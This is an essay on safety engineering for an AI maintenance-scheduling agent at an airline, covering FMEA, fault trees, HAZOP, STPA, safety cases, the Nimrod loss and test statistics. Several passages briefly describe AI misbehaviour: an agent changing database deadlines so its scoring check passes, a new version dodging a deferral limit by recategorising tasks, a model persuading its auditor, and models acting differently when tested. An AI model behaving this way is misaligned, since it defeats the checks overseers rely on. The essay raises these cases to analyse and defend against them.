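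Amendment 2 to ICAO Annex 19 leaves data protection much as it was. It mainly tightens the conditions for sharing, by requiring those who exchange safety information to take measures to ensure that it is used only for safety. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Adoption and Implementation of ICAO Annex 19 (Safety Management)* (2026) lists data protection among the amendment's key enhancements, but ICAO's history of the annex attributes the stronger legal safeguards to Amendment 1, which ICAO adopted in 2016.

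The new rules may not affect an airline immediately, because they take effect through national law. In Tanzania, for example, the existing regulations remain in force until the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority writes the amendment into them.

The guidance is also late. ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Developments* gave the end of 2024 as the expected date for an advance version of the fifth edition of the *Safety Management Manual*. In *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, Belshaw (2026) told the international federation of air traffic controllers that the date had slipped to the end of 2025 and then to the first half of 2026. He attributes the last delay to a postponed review of the amendment and a shortage of resources. In late November 2026, ICAO's website still offered the fourth edition, from 2018. The first edition of a companion volume, the *Safety Intelligence Manual*,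 is already out and covers the collection and analysis of safety data.

### Quality management and compliance

Many companies that have an SMS also have a quality management system and a compliance programme. A quality management system is meant to ensure that a product or service consistently meets its specification and satisfies the customer. A compliance programme checks that the company obeys the law and its own rules. Like an SMS, both use audits, records and corrective actions. ICAO allows companies to combine their SMS with other management systems.

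An SMS also covers hazards that break no rule. Suppose the agent books nine inspections for the same night, and four mechanics have to finish them before the morning departures. The inspections are all within their deadlines, the mechanics' hours are legal, and the schedule meets the airline's specification, so a quality auditor and a compliance auditor could both approve it. But a mechanic who is rushing may miss a crack. The airline's SMS gives the mechanics a way to report the hazard and requires a manager to deal with it.

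ICAO describes compliance with safety regulations as the foundation of an SMS. An audit against the manufacturer's schedule could have found the overdue engine-mount inspection, and a mechanic would have fixed the compliance problem by inspecting the mount. The safety manager still had to find out why the agent could move a deadline and why the planner had let it do so.

An SMS can itself become a compliance exercise. ICAO warns that an organisation that meets all the requirements is still likely to underperform without a good safety culture. An inspector can easily confirm that the airline has a signed policy, a safety manager and a hazard log, but it is much harder to find out whether the planner would have reported his mistake.

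## The analyses that find the hazards

A safety case takes its hazards from a log, and a safety management system (SMS) requires someone to look for hazards but does not prescribe how. Engineers use separate techniques to find the hazards, and one worksheet can serve both the safety case and the SMS. The safety manager copies the worksheet's findings into the hazard log, and the safety case addresses each entry, so a hazard that the analysts miss will be absent from both the log and the safety case.

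Suppose the airline had run four of these techniques before its scheduling agent started work. At that point, the agent is allowed to defer any task by ten days when the hangar is full, a night planner approves its deferrals, and the blocking program takes its deadlines from the database.

### Three older techniques

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail, what the effects would be and what might cause the failure. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes how the analyst gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10, for the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the difficulty of detecting it, and multiplies them to get a Risk Priority Number. Engineers deal with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

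At the airline, the agent misreading 03/04 might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, and the database supplying yesterday's bookings might score 4 × 6 × 2 = 48. But the marks are rankings, and multiplying rankings can mislead. A crash of the blocking program that released an overdue aircraft might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, which is lower than the score for the outdated bookings, even though those would at worst waste a night in the hangar.

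A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with logic gates. Under an AND gate every cause must occur, and under an OR gate any one is enough. For an aircraft to leave with an inspection overdue, the agent must plan the inspection too late, the planner must approve the plan *and* the blocking program must release the aircraft. If these happen one time in 100, one in 10 and one in 1,000, the tree gives

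1/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = one inspection in a million.

Nuclear engineers combine many such trees into a probabilistic risk assessment of a whole plant. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the causes are independent, and here they are not. A moved deadline gets past the blocking program every time, and probably past a busy planner too. The true probability is then close to one in 100, ten thousand times the calculated one. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call such linked failures common cause failures and list them among the main difficulties in analysing complex systems.

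Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s. A team combines each function of the system with guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *part of*, *early* and *other than*. For the function "send tonight's work plan to the hangar", *part of* might suggest that the plan arrives without its last page, and *early* might suggest that the agent sends the plan before it knows which aircraft are running late.

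The guide words make people consider things they would otherwise skip, but they can produce too many questions to manage easily. Forty functions with three properties each, combined with eight guide words, make 960 questions. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number can grow this quickly, and that the result depends heavily on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together.

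HAZOP also assumes that trouble begins with a deviation from what the designers intended. A team that applied the guideword *more* to "defer task" would have to ask how many deferrals were too many, but the airline never set a number. A good team would notice the gap and raise it, though a team tired after 700 questions might write "not applicable" and move on.

### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step analysis based on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. She argued in the early 2000s that accidents in software-heavy systems mostly start with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part.

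The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are deaths and injuries, in the air or in the hangar. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings (Leveson, quoted in Dobbe 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*). An aircraft in service with an overdue inspection is a hazard under this definition.

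Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The director of maintenance sets the agent's instructions, the agent assigns and defers tasks, the planner approves deferrals, and all three get the state of each aircraft from the database. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. A person's process model is what they believe, and the agent's is mostly whatever the database contains.

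The analysts then take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. For "defer task", the answers might be these:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Work inside a fuel tank overruns, and the agent does not defer an electrical test on the same aircraft | Explosion in the hangar |
| Given when unsafe | The agent defers an engine-mount inspection although the aircraft has no other free night before the deadline | Aircraft flies overdue |
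| Given too early | The agent defers an inspection at noon because the hangar is full; a space opens at six, and nobody restores the inspection | Inspection misses its last chance before the deadline |
| Given too late | The agent defers a job after mechanics have opened the engine cowling | Mechanics close it in a hurry and leave a latch undone |
| Stopped too soon | The agent ends a deferral before the spare part arrives | Mechanics refit the worn part |
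| Applied too long | The agent renews the same deferral whenever the hangar is full | Aircraft flies overdue for weeks |

The last step is to work out why each unsafe action would occur. For the deferral that goes on too long, the causes are that renewals have no limit and the deadline moves. Because the deadline moves, the agent's process model shows the inspection as on time, and nobody receives feedback that includes the original date.

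Reversing the unsafe action gives a safety constraint: *the agent must not defer a safety-critical inspection past the deadline in the manufacturer's schedule, whether in one deferral or several.* To enforce it, the airline needs a protected copy of the deadlines, which, without this analysis, it added only after the mechanic's report. The constraint also exposes a mistake in the airline's rule, because even a single ten-day deferral can go past the manufacturer's deadline.

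### A hazard with no failure

Suppose the airline also has a flight-planning program that uses the same inspection deadlines as the agent. The program keeps aircraft near home when an inspection is close and sends the others away for a week at a time. When the agent defers an inspection, the aircraft appears to have ten days left before it is due, so the program sends it away. The aircraft then spends no night in the hangar, and as the new deadline approaches, the agent defers the inspection again.

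An analyst doing an FMEA would check the agent, the database, the flight-planning program and the planner, and could pass all four. The agent defers within its authority, the database stores the date it receives, the program follows its rule, and the planner approves a permitted request. Drawing the control structure reveals the loop, because it shows that the agent changes a date the flight-planning program depends on. An experienced engineer might spot the loop without STPA, but the FMEA worksheet has no row for it.

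Dobbe cites a real accident of this form, the crash of a Tesla in Florida in May 2016. The car's Autopilot was on but did not brake for a truck crossing its path, and the driver died. American investigators found that the system was not designed to identify the crossing truck and could not have done so. They also found that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe follows Leveson in holding that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

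### Why learned systems strain these methods

A HAZOP team at a chemical plant can look up whether a valve should be open, but no document specifies how the model inside the scheduling agent should read a mechanic's note, because its developers trained it on examples. McDermid and colleagues suggest starting from the general ways learned systems go wrong, such as distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training. Analysts would then ask what each would mean in a particular setting, for example whether a car that learned to drive in France would misread German road signs. McDermid and colleagues admit that the idea is still speculative.

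FMEA needs parts that an analyst can examine separately, and a trained model has none. A research scientist interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said that in large models the functions lie in a distributed representation and "the boundaries are not there anymore". The airline can analyse its database and its approval screen as parts, but one model both reads the dates and chooses the deferrals. Adding a second model as a checker may help less than the fault tree suggests. McDermid and colleagues point out that two models with the same training data are likely to share limitations, so their errors may coincide.

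Analysts also need to know what a system is for. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor that carmakers might mount on one wheel, on all four or on an axle. Analysing every arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recommends agents with one narrow task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. Foreseeable misuse is even harder to list, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

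Finally, a change to the model can make the analysis out of date. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and repeatedly found losses that arose because safeguards had not kept up with retraining, an update or a new use. A new version of the scheduling agent might avoid the ten-day limit by filing an inspection under another category. The control structure diagram would look the same, but the airline would have to repeat much of the analysis behind it.

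### Trials on AI

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed FMEA for companies' internal audits of AI. They knew of nobody who had used it to examine ethical risks in large AI products. Much of the evidence since then comes from one group of researchers. In a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, FMEA and STPA, and ten minutes discussing it. The practitioners liked the structure but doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined application. They also expected resistance at work, where product teams are rewarded for launches. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". These were first impressions from people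 without training in safety engineering, so they are better evidence about the companies than about the methods.

The group then tried both methods on a product that generates images from text (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond the ML Model*). They gathered information from eight developers and evaluators and fifteen artists, and analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with others, and using the product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. Both methods found social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, even though the analysts had little detail about the model. However, one person led all six analyses, so what she learned from one could have helped with the next, and we cannot tell from the study which method finds more.

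The 2024 study gives a better example of what STPA adds. One of the three systems it examined warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy acceptable, a baby could die because a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect alert. The analysts found that hazard by studying the data, the model and the doctor together. None of the three systems was an AI agent.

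Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied a hypothetical AI agent. He started from a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI company does its own research with a model it does not fully trust, and wants to stop the model from leaking company secrets. He pursued one of eighteen listed hazards and developed four unsafe control actions in detail. In one, staff detect a leak but delay the shutdown because managers want the research finished. In another, the model persuades the human auditor to approve its work. Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

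That conclusion is plausible, but the exercise is weak support for it. Mylius worked at a desk on an imaginary deployment, and the sketch he compared his results with wasn't meant to be exhaustive. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. A fairer test would give the same system to two teams, one using STPA and one using no set method, and none of these trials did that. He also reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in existing services. Google judged that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is stronger evidence because the incidents were real, but Google made the judgement with hindsight, and the pilot concerned the reliability of its services, not AI.

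Doshi and colleagues' analysis comes closest to the airline's case. They consider an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the colleagues why. No attacker is involved, and reading the calendar and sending an email are each harmless alone. Using an adapted version of STPA, the researchers concluded that notification emails must leave out private information, and they turned this requirement into a rule that a program outside the agent could enforce on every email. They then ran automated checks on a mathematical model of the system. For runs up to a fixed length, the checks quickly found leaks without such rules and none with them. The guarantee depends on private information being labeled correctly, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement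 program for a working agent.

These analyses take skilled labour, so Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose that language models do part of an STPA under human supervision. Such tools can create hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found, among other hazards, that one tool could email a report before the errors in it were resolved.

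### Starting from capabilities

Developers of frontier AI usually start by choosing a severe outcome, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They then work out which abilities a model would need to cause it or help someone else cause it, and test for those abilities. If the model has them, the developer applies safeguards that it committed to in advance. In 2025 Mylius found that developers' frontier safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no structured way of finding hazards.

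This has an advantage for general-purpose models, because the developer can run the tests before anyone knows how customers will use the model. The tests also cover dangers that no customer would look for. The airline has no reason to find out whether the model behind its scheduling agent could help somebody make a biological weapon, and an STPA of the hangar would not cover that risk.

But a model can defer the same inspection three times without any remarkable ability. A developer could test for every dangerous capability on its list, correctly find none, and still sell the airline an agent that leaves aircraft overdue for inspection. Test scores are also hard to interpret on their own. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get round a model's safeguards sometimes have success rates in the tens of percent, whereas a safety engineer may be aiming for at most one dangerous failure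 in a million operations. Whether such a success rate is alarming depends on what the model is connected to.

STPA also has gaps. It doesn't estimate likelihoods, so the airline would need another method to decide which of the six unsafe deferrals to fix first. Like the capability approach, it starts from a list of bad outcomes that somebody chose. If the airline had listed only harm to passengers, its analysts would have had no reason to consider the open fuel tank. Rismani and colleagues reply in the 2024 study that a written list at least lets others who read it see what is missing.

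Mylius recommends combining the two approaches by using capability test results to correct the assumptions in an STPA. The airline could do this at the next update. Its engineers have assumed that the agent can change only the parts of the database that its account allows. If the developer reports that the new version is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the engineers can no longer rely on that assumption and should check the blocking program again before installing the update.

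## Failures nobody has listed: what a safety case can say

The safety case for the airline's scheduling agent comes down to three lines:

1. The hazard log contains every significant hazard.
2. The airline has controlled the risk from each hazard in the log.
3. Therefore the agent is acceptably safe.

The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* describes the core of a safety case in nearly the same way, and adds that somebody must keep checking the controls. The inference works as long as the remaining risks are also acceptable when added together. Engineers can test line 2 entry by entry, but no number of entries can prove line 1, because the log could still be missing a hazard. Limiting line 1 to "significant" hazards doesn't help, because analysts have to think of a hazard before they can dismiss it as insignificant.

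Engineers can prove that a list of failures is complete when they can check every possibility. The blocking program compares a date with a deadline and either releases the aircraft or holds it, so an engineer could check every combination. But the agent reads mechanics' notes. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰⁰ possible strings of 200 words, and nobody can sort those into safe and unsafe in advance. Even a complete check of the software would not cover the planner who approves everything without reading it.

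### Arguing that the search was thorough

Hawkins's developers could not prove their log complete, so they argued that qualified people had searched for hazards by a rigorous method. The airline could also estimate how many hazards its search missed. Suppose two teams analyse the agent separately. One finds 30 hazards and the other finds 24, with 20 in common. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 30, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 24 are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 36. The two teams have listed 34 between them, so about two are missing.

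Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. But the method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the hazards the first team found than the ones it missed. Two teams with the same training and the same accident reports will tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones. If both listed the same 30 hazards, the formula would estimate that they had missed none. A small overlap is good evidence of a poor search, but a large one may only show that the teams think alike, so it is weak evidence that they searched well.

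An organisation can also go through all the steps of a search without really looking, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer finished it in 2005, the year before Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan.

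Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most probably came from a tank that overflowed while the aircraft was refuelling in flight. A relief valve let the fuel out, as designed. The fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through the joints and reached a hot-air duct in an enclosed bay. In that case, no part of the aircraft failed. The next most likely source was a leaking pipe coupling.

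The regulator of British military flying compares the safety case with the real aircraft in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*:

| What the authors of the safety case wrote | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
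| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational fleet had about one leak a fortnight |

If the figure in the last row covered all the couplings on an aircraft, it would have taken nearly 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night to produce one leak every two weeks. The manufacturer left 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% "unclassified".

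Both premises of the argument were false. It left out the hazard from the relief valve just forward of the bay, although fuel had already been seen escaping from this valve during refuelling on aircraft in the fleet and re-entering the fuselage further back. It also relied on fire protection that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority points out that this second error could have discouraged anyone from thinking harder about fire, because the problem appeared to be solved.

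According to the review, almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. Haddon-Cave calls the result *paper safety*, in which an organisation produces safety documents at the expense of real safety. The manufacturer handed over the safety case during a PowerPoint session, and the customer signed it off. Afterwards, people could open the full version from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's site. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

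In a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommends, Kelly described several ways of falling into paper safety. In one, the safety case sets the goal "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as evidence. The word "identified" removes premise 1 from the argument, so nobody has to defend it. The airline's case comes close to doing the same, because it defines "acceptably safe" in terms of identified hazards.

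### Whether arguing for safety hides hazards

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and objects that people can always construct one, even for an unsafe system. In a set of slides, *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she blames confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that support a goal one already has, and she thinks reviewers have it too.

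This could happen at the airline. An engineer who has to support the goal "the risk from overdue inspections is ALARP" will look for tests that the blocking program passed. If asked instead to get an overdue aircraft into the air, the same engineer would soon try moving the inspection deadline.

Leveson overstates the role of the safety case in the Nimrod accident, though. She writes on one slide that the inquiry placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave listed the safety case as one of seven factors, along with the original design, an ageing fleet and budget cuts, and he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. But he agrees with her about the bias, complaining that authors set out to show that an aircraft is safe when they should ask what might make it unsafe.

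Leveson would instead have the regulator prescribe the analysis. She argued on an engineers' mailing list in 2014 that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. She is only partly right, because a prescribed process stops a company from skipping awkward questions but cannot make people look hard for the answers, especially late in a HAZOP, when the team has already worked through hundreds of questions.

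Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster and helped to develop the safety case rules there, replies to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging the cases they receive. He also cites a 2003 literature review by Vectra, a consultancy, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved the identification of hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. However, the review was about perceived benefits, and Wilkinson concedes that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are rare, and researchers struggle to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes.

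His reply also depends on having enough regulators. Leveson counted about 100 staff, all with a master's degree or equivalent training, overseeing 105 offshore installations in Norway. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. If regulators correct confirmation bias by challenging safety cases, American inspectors could have done very little to correct it.

Another remedy is to have somebody argue that the system is unsafe. Such an argument is sometimes called a risk case. On the same mailing list in 2014, the safety engineer Matthew Squair called for "pitiless" reviews by people with no stake in the system, and said he would trust a safety case more if its authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. At the airline, a second team would get a copy of the agent and a month to convince the director of maintenance not to use it.

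The name "risk case" causes confusion because Haddon-Cave used it for something else. His "Risk Case" was a renamed safety case, shorter and written in-house, which he defined as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". He hoped the new name would remind people that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses the old name and definition. Feakins and colleagues treat the rejection as a reason to doubt a 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues that reviewers of AI systems should read risk cases alongside safety cases. They add that Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case, not accompany it.

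That is true of Haddon-Cave's version but is a weak objection to Squair's. An organisation can refuse to rename its safety cases and still have good reason to pay a second team to argue against them. The better objection is that no system is absolutely safe, so the second team will always find something to argue. The director of maintenance would still have to judge how much its findings matter. The team can also argue only from hazards it has thought of.

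### Recording the doubts

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced a method that builds the opposing argument into the safety case. Whoever writes the case must search systematically for defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt, and record how they answered each one. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. Suppose the airline claims that no aircraft flies with an inspection overdue, and cites its monthly count of zero. The mechanic's old printout, which shows an inspection 24 days late, rebuts the claim. Discovering that the agent can move the deadlines used in the count undercuts the evidence, even if nobody has found an overdue aircraft.

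Bloomfield and Rushby also want most steps in the argument to be deductive, so that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. Showing that the overdue inspections and the incompatible jobs are controlled does not guarantee that the agent is safe. To make that step deductive, the airline has to claim explicitly that there are no other significant hazards, and a reviewer can then challenge that claim.

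*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that safety case authors also write counterclaims and whole counter-cases to guard against confirmation bias. These serve much the same purpose as Squair's argument for why a system is unsafe, but they remain in the same file as the case they oppose.

Some doubts about a safety case have no answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried the method on part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim was that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day, and the evidence for it had a defeater. Under Assurance 2.0, whoever writes the case can defeat the defeater, mitigate the problem, or accept it as a residual doubt, which means that whoever deploys the system accepts a residual risk. For the exercise, Barrett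 and colleagues assumed that the doubt was minor and concerned how quickly the monitoring detected attacks, not whether it did. They found that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, so practitioners have to set one for each system.

Setting the threshold as a single number for confidence in the whole case can reward omissions. Suppose a case has ten independent claims, all of which must be true, and the reviewers are 95% confident in each. Their confidence in the conclusion is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the authors forget a hazard, only nine claims remain and the figure rises to 63%. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves argue that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement.

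Researchers have also tried to make the search for defeaters less dependent on inspiration. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the defeaters found in published safety cases into types that reviewers could use as a checklist. Nobody had tested it with users when it was published. Such a checklist should help reviewers remember familiar kinds of doubt, but it is based on past cases, few of which concern anything like a scheduling agent.

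Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a justified belief is *indefeasibility*, which in practice means that the people writing a safety case have looked so thoroughly that they cannot imagine any new information that would change the conclusion. This standard is demanding, but it depends on what they can imagine, and an unlisted failure mode is by definition something they have not imagined. Assurance 2.0 makes them look harder and record what they found, but it gives them no way to know when they have found everything.

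### Controls that work whatever the cause

The airline can avoid part of the problem by controlling outcomes. Once the blocking program has its own copy of the deadlines, it holds every overdue aircraft on the ground, whether the agent misread a date, dropped a task or did something nobody has thought of. The safety case no longer has to list every way an inspection could become overdue.

Limits work in a similar way. If the agent can move at most twenty tasks a night, a failure can affect at most twenty tasks that night, whatever its cause. The airline can also give the night planner a switch that turns the agent off and restores the last schedule a person checked. The switch is only useful if the planners can still do the scheduling themselves, so they need regular practice. Engineers usually combine several such layers, which the nuclear industry calls defence in depth.

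These controls reduce the completeness problem but do not remove it. The airline must still list the outcomes it wants to prevent, though there are far fewer outcomes than causes. The blocking program does not help mechanics who have to finish nine inspections before morning, because none of the nine is overdue. A shutdown also has to come in time, since turning off the agent on Tuesday will not help an aircraft that left on Monday with a cracked mount.

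The layers must also exist. A fire suppression system in the Nimrod's bay would have been this kind of control, since it would have acted on a fire from either the relief valve or a leaking coupling. The safety case relied on such a system, but nobody had checked that it was there, and a ten-minute inspection of the aircraft would have shown that it was not.

### How much a clean test run proves

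Testing can quantify failures that nobody has listed. The airline runs the agent many times and counts the unsafe schedules, without needing to know in advance what might cause them.

The formula for the 10,000 simulated flights works for any number of trials. If *p* is the true chance of an unsafe schedule, the chance that *n* independent schedules are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

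(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So after 3,000 clean schedules, the airline can claim at best that no more than 0.1% are unsafe. If the true rate were any higher, the tests would have had at least a 95% chance of finding an unsafe schedule. At one schedule a night, a rate of 0.1% would still produce an unsafe schedule about every three years.

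If one of the 3,000 schedules turns out to be unsafe, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%. The airline will probably want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. It should be careful about how often it does this, because at a true rate of 0.1%, one run in twenty will be clean by luck. If the fixes make no difference, an airline that keeps restarting is more likely than not to get a clean run within fourteen attempts.

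Under this formula, very low target failure rates require impractically long tests. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand machines running at once.

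Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected a popular way around it, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. Suppose the airline had two scheduling models, each unsafe one time in a thousand. If they failed independently, they would fail together one time in a million. But to show that they are independent at that level, the airline would have to test the pair about three million times, which is what it was trying to avoid.

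Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who knows only that a system has run for a given time without failure should expect only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. So 3,000 nights without failure would justify about even odds on the next 3,000. Other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the record of earlier products, improves the odds, but they found that even all of it combined falls far short of establishing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

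Both papers were about ordinary software. Even the modest claim of 0.1% is hard to defend for AI, because the formula depends on assumptions that an AI agent easily violates.

**Independent trials.** The airline might produce its 3,000 schedules by making a hundred small variations on each of thirty real nights. If the agent handles all the variations on a night the same way, the airline really has only thirty trials, and the upper limit is about 10%. Failures in use can also happen together. If a thousand airlines use the same model, an average of one unsafe schedule in a thousand could mean that one airline gets an unsafe schedule each night. The same average could also come from a much more dangerous pattern, in which all thousand get one on the same night about once every three years, perhaps because of an unusual date.

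**The test assumes an unchanged system.** Three thousand real nights would take more than eight years, and no supplier will leave a model unchanged that long. If the supplier updates it every three months, the airline gets about ninety real schedules from each version, enough to support a limit of about 3%. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" made a similar mistake. They counted thirty years of flying as one long test, although the aircraft had aged, engineers had modified it, and the air force had used it much more heavily from the late 1990s.

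It is hard to make tests resemble real use. Running all 3,000 schedules on real nights would take too long, so most have to be simulated, and the simulation may leave out whatever causes failures. Real users also adapt. Once mechanics learn that the agent moves a job forward when the note says "urgent", they will write it on jobs that aren't urgent, and the agent will get notes unlike those in the tests. Some AI models also detect signs that they are being tested and may then behave differently, which ordinary programs don't do.

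The airline needs a reliable way to recognise which schedules were unsafe. If its scoring program takes the deadlines from the database, the agent can pass every time by changing them there. The 3/*n* formula covers unlisted causes of an unsafe schedule, but only for kinds of harm that somebody thought to score.

All four assumptions are much easier to satisfy for the blocking program than for the agent. The program is small, and the airline can keep the same version for years. An engineer can generate three million release attempts with different dates, aircraft and deadlines, run them overnight, and work out the right answer to each from the manufacturer's schedule. If the program gets every answer right, the formula supports a failure rate of one in a million, provided that the attempts include unusual cases, such as a missing deadline or an aircraft that appears twice in the records.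 The airline has no equivalent program for mechanics who are too rushed to see a crack, so its tests provide no useful information about that risk.

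## Failures nobody has listed: what a safety management system can learn

The airline's tests could not show how often a rushed mechanic misses a crack. But if a mechanic finds a long crack on Wednesday in a mount that a colleague passed on Monday, she can report it, and the airline learns something no simulation would have revealed. The main argument for relying on a safety management system (SMS) to deal with unlisted failures is that people usually meet a new failure first in a harmless form and can report it, so the airline can add it to the hazard log before it hurts anyone.

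A safety management system can learn from harmless events only if they are far more common than accidents, somebody notices and reports them, and a manager acts on the reports. The agent and its surroundings also have to stay much the same, or earlier lessons will not apply. Some failures have no harmless form, so the airline has to be able to survive the first one.

### Whether the warning comes first

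Suppose that each time a certain failure occurs, it ends in disaster with probability *a*. If it does not, somebody reports it with probability *r*. The chance that a report comes before the first disaster is

(1 − *a*)*r* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*]

Based on the earlier figures, *a* is about one in 100,000 for each flight with an engine-mount inspection overdue. The aircraft with the moved deadline made about 110 flights before the mechanic noticed, so *r* is roughly one in 100. The formula gives a 99.9% chance that the warning comes first.

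A warning is much less likely to come before an accident for the agent's other hazard, an electrical test on an aircraft with an open fuel tank. If one such clash in ten causes an explosion, and staff again report one in 100, a report comes before the first explosion only 8% of the time. Even if staff reported every clash, the explosion would come first one time in ten.

Better reporting helps most between these extremes. If one event in 1,000 ends in disaster, increasing the reporting rate from one event in 1,000 to one in ten raises the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 99%. The formula gives only the chance of getting that warning, and the airline still has to act on it.

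### The warnings at Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a charted route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the Potomac's eastern shore at the route's maximum height would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident.

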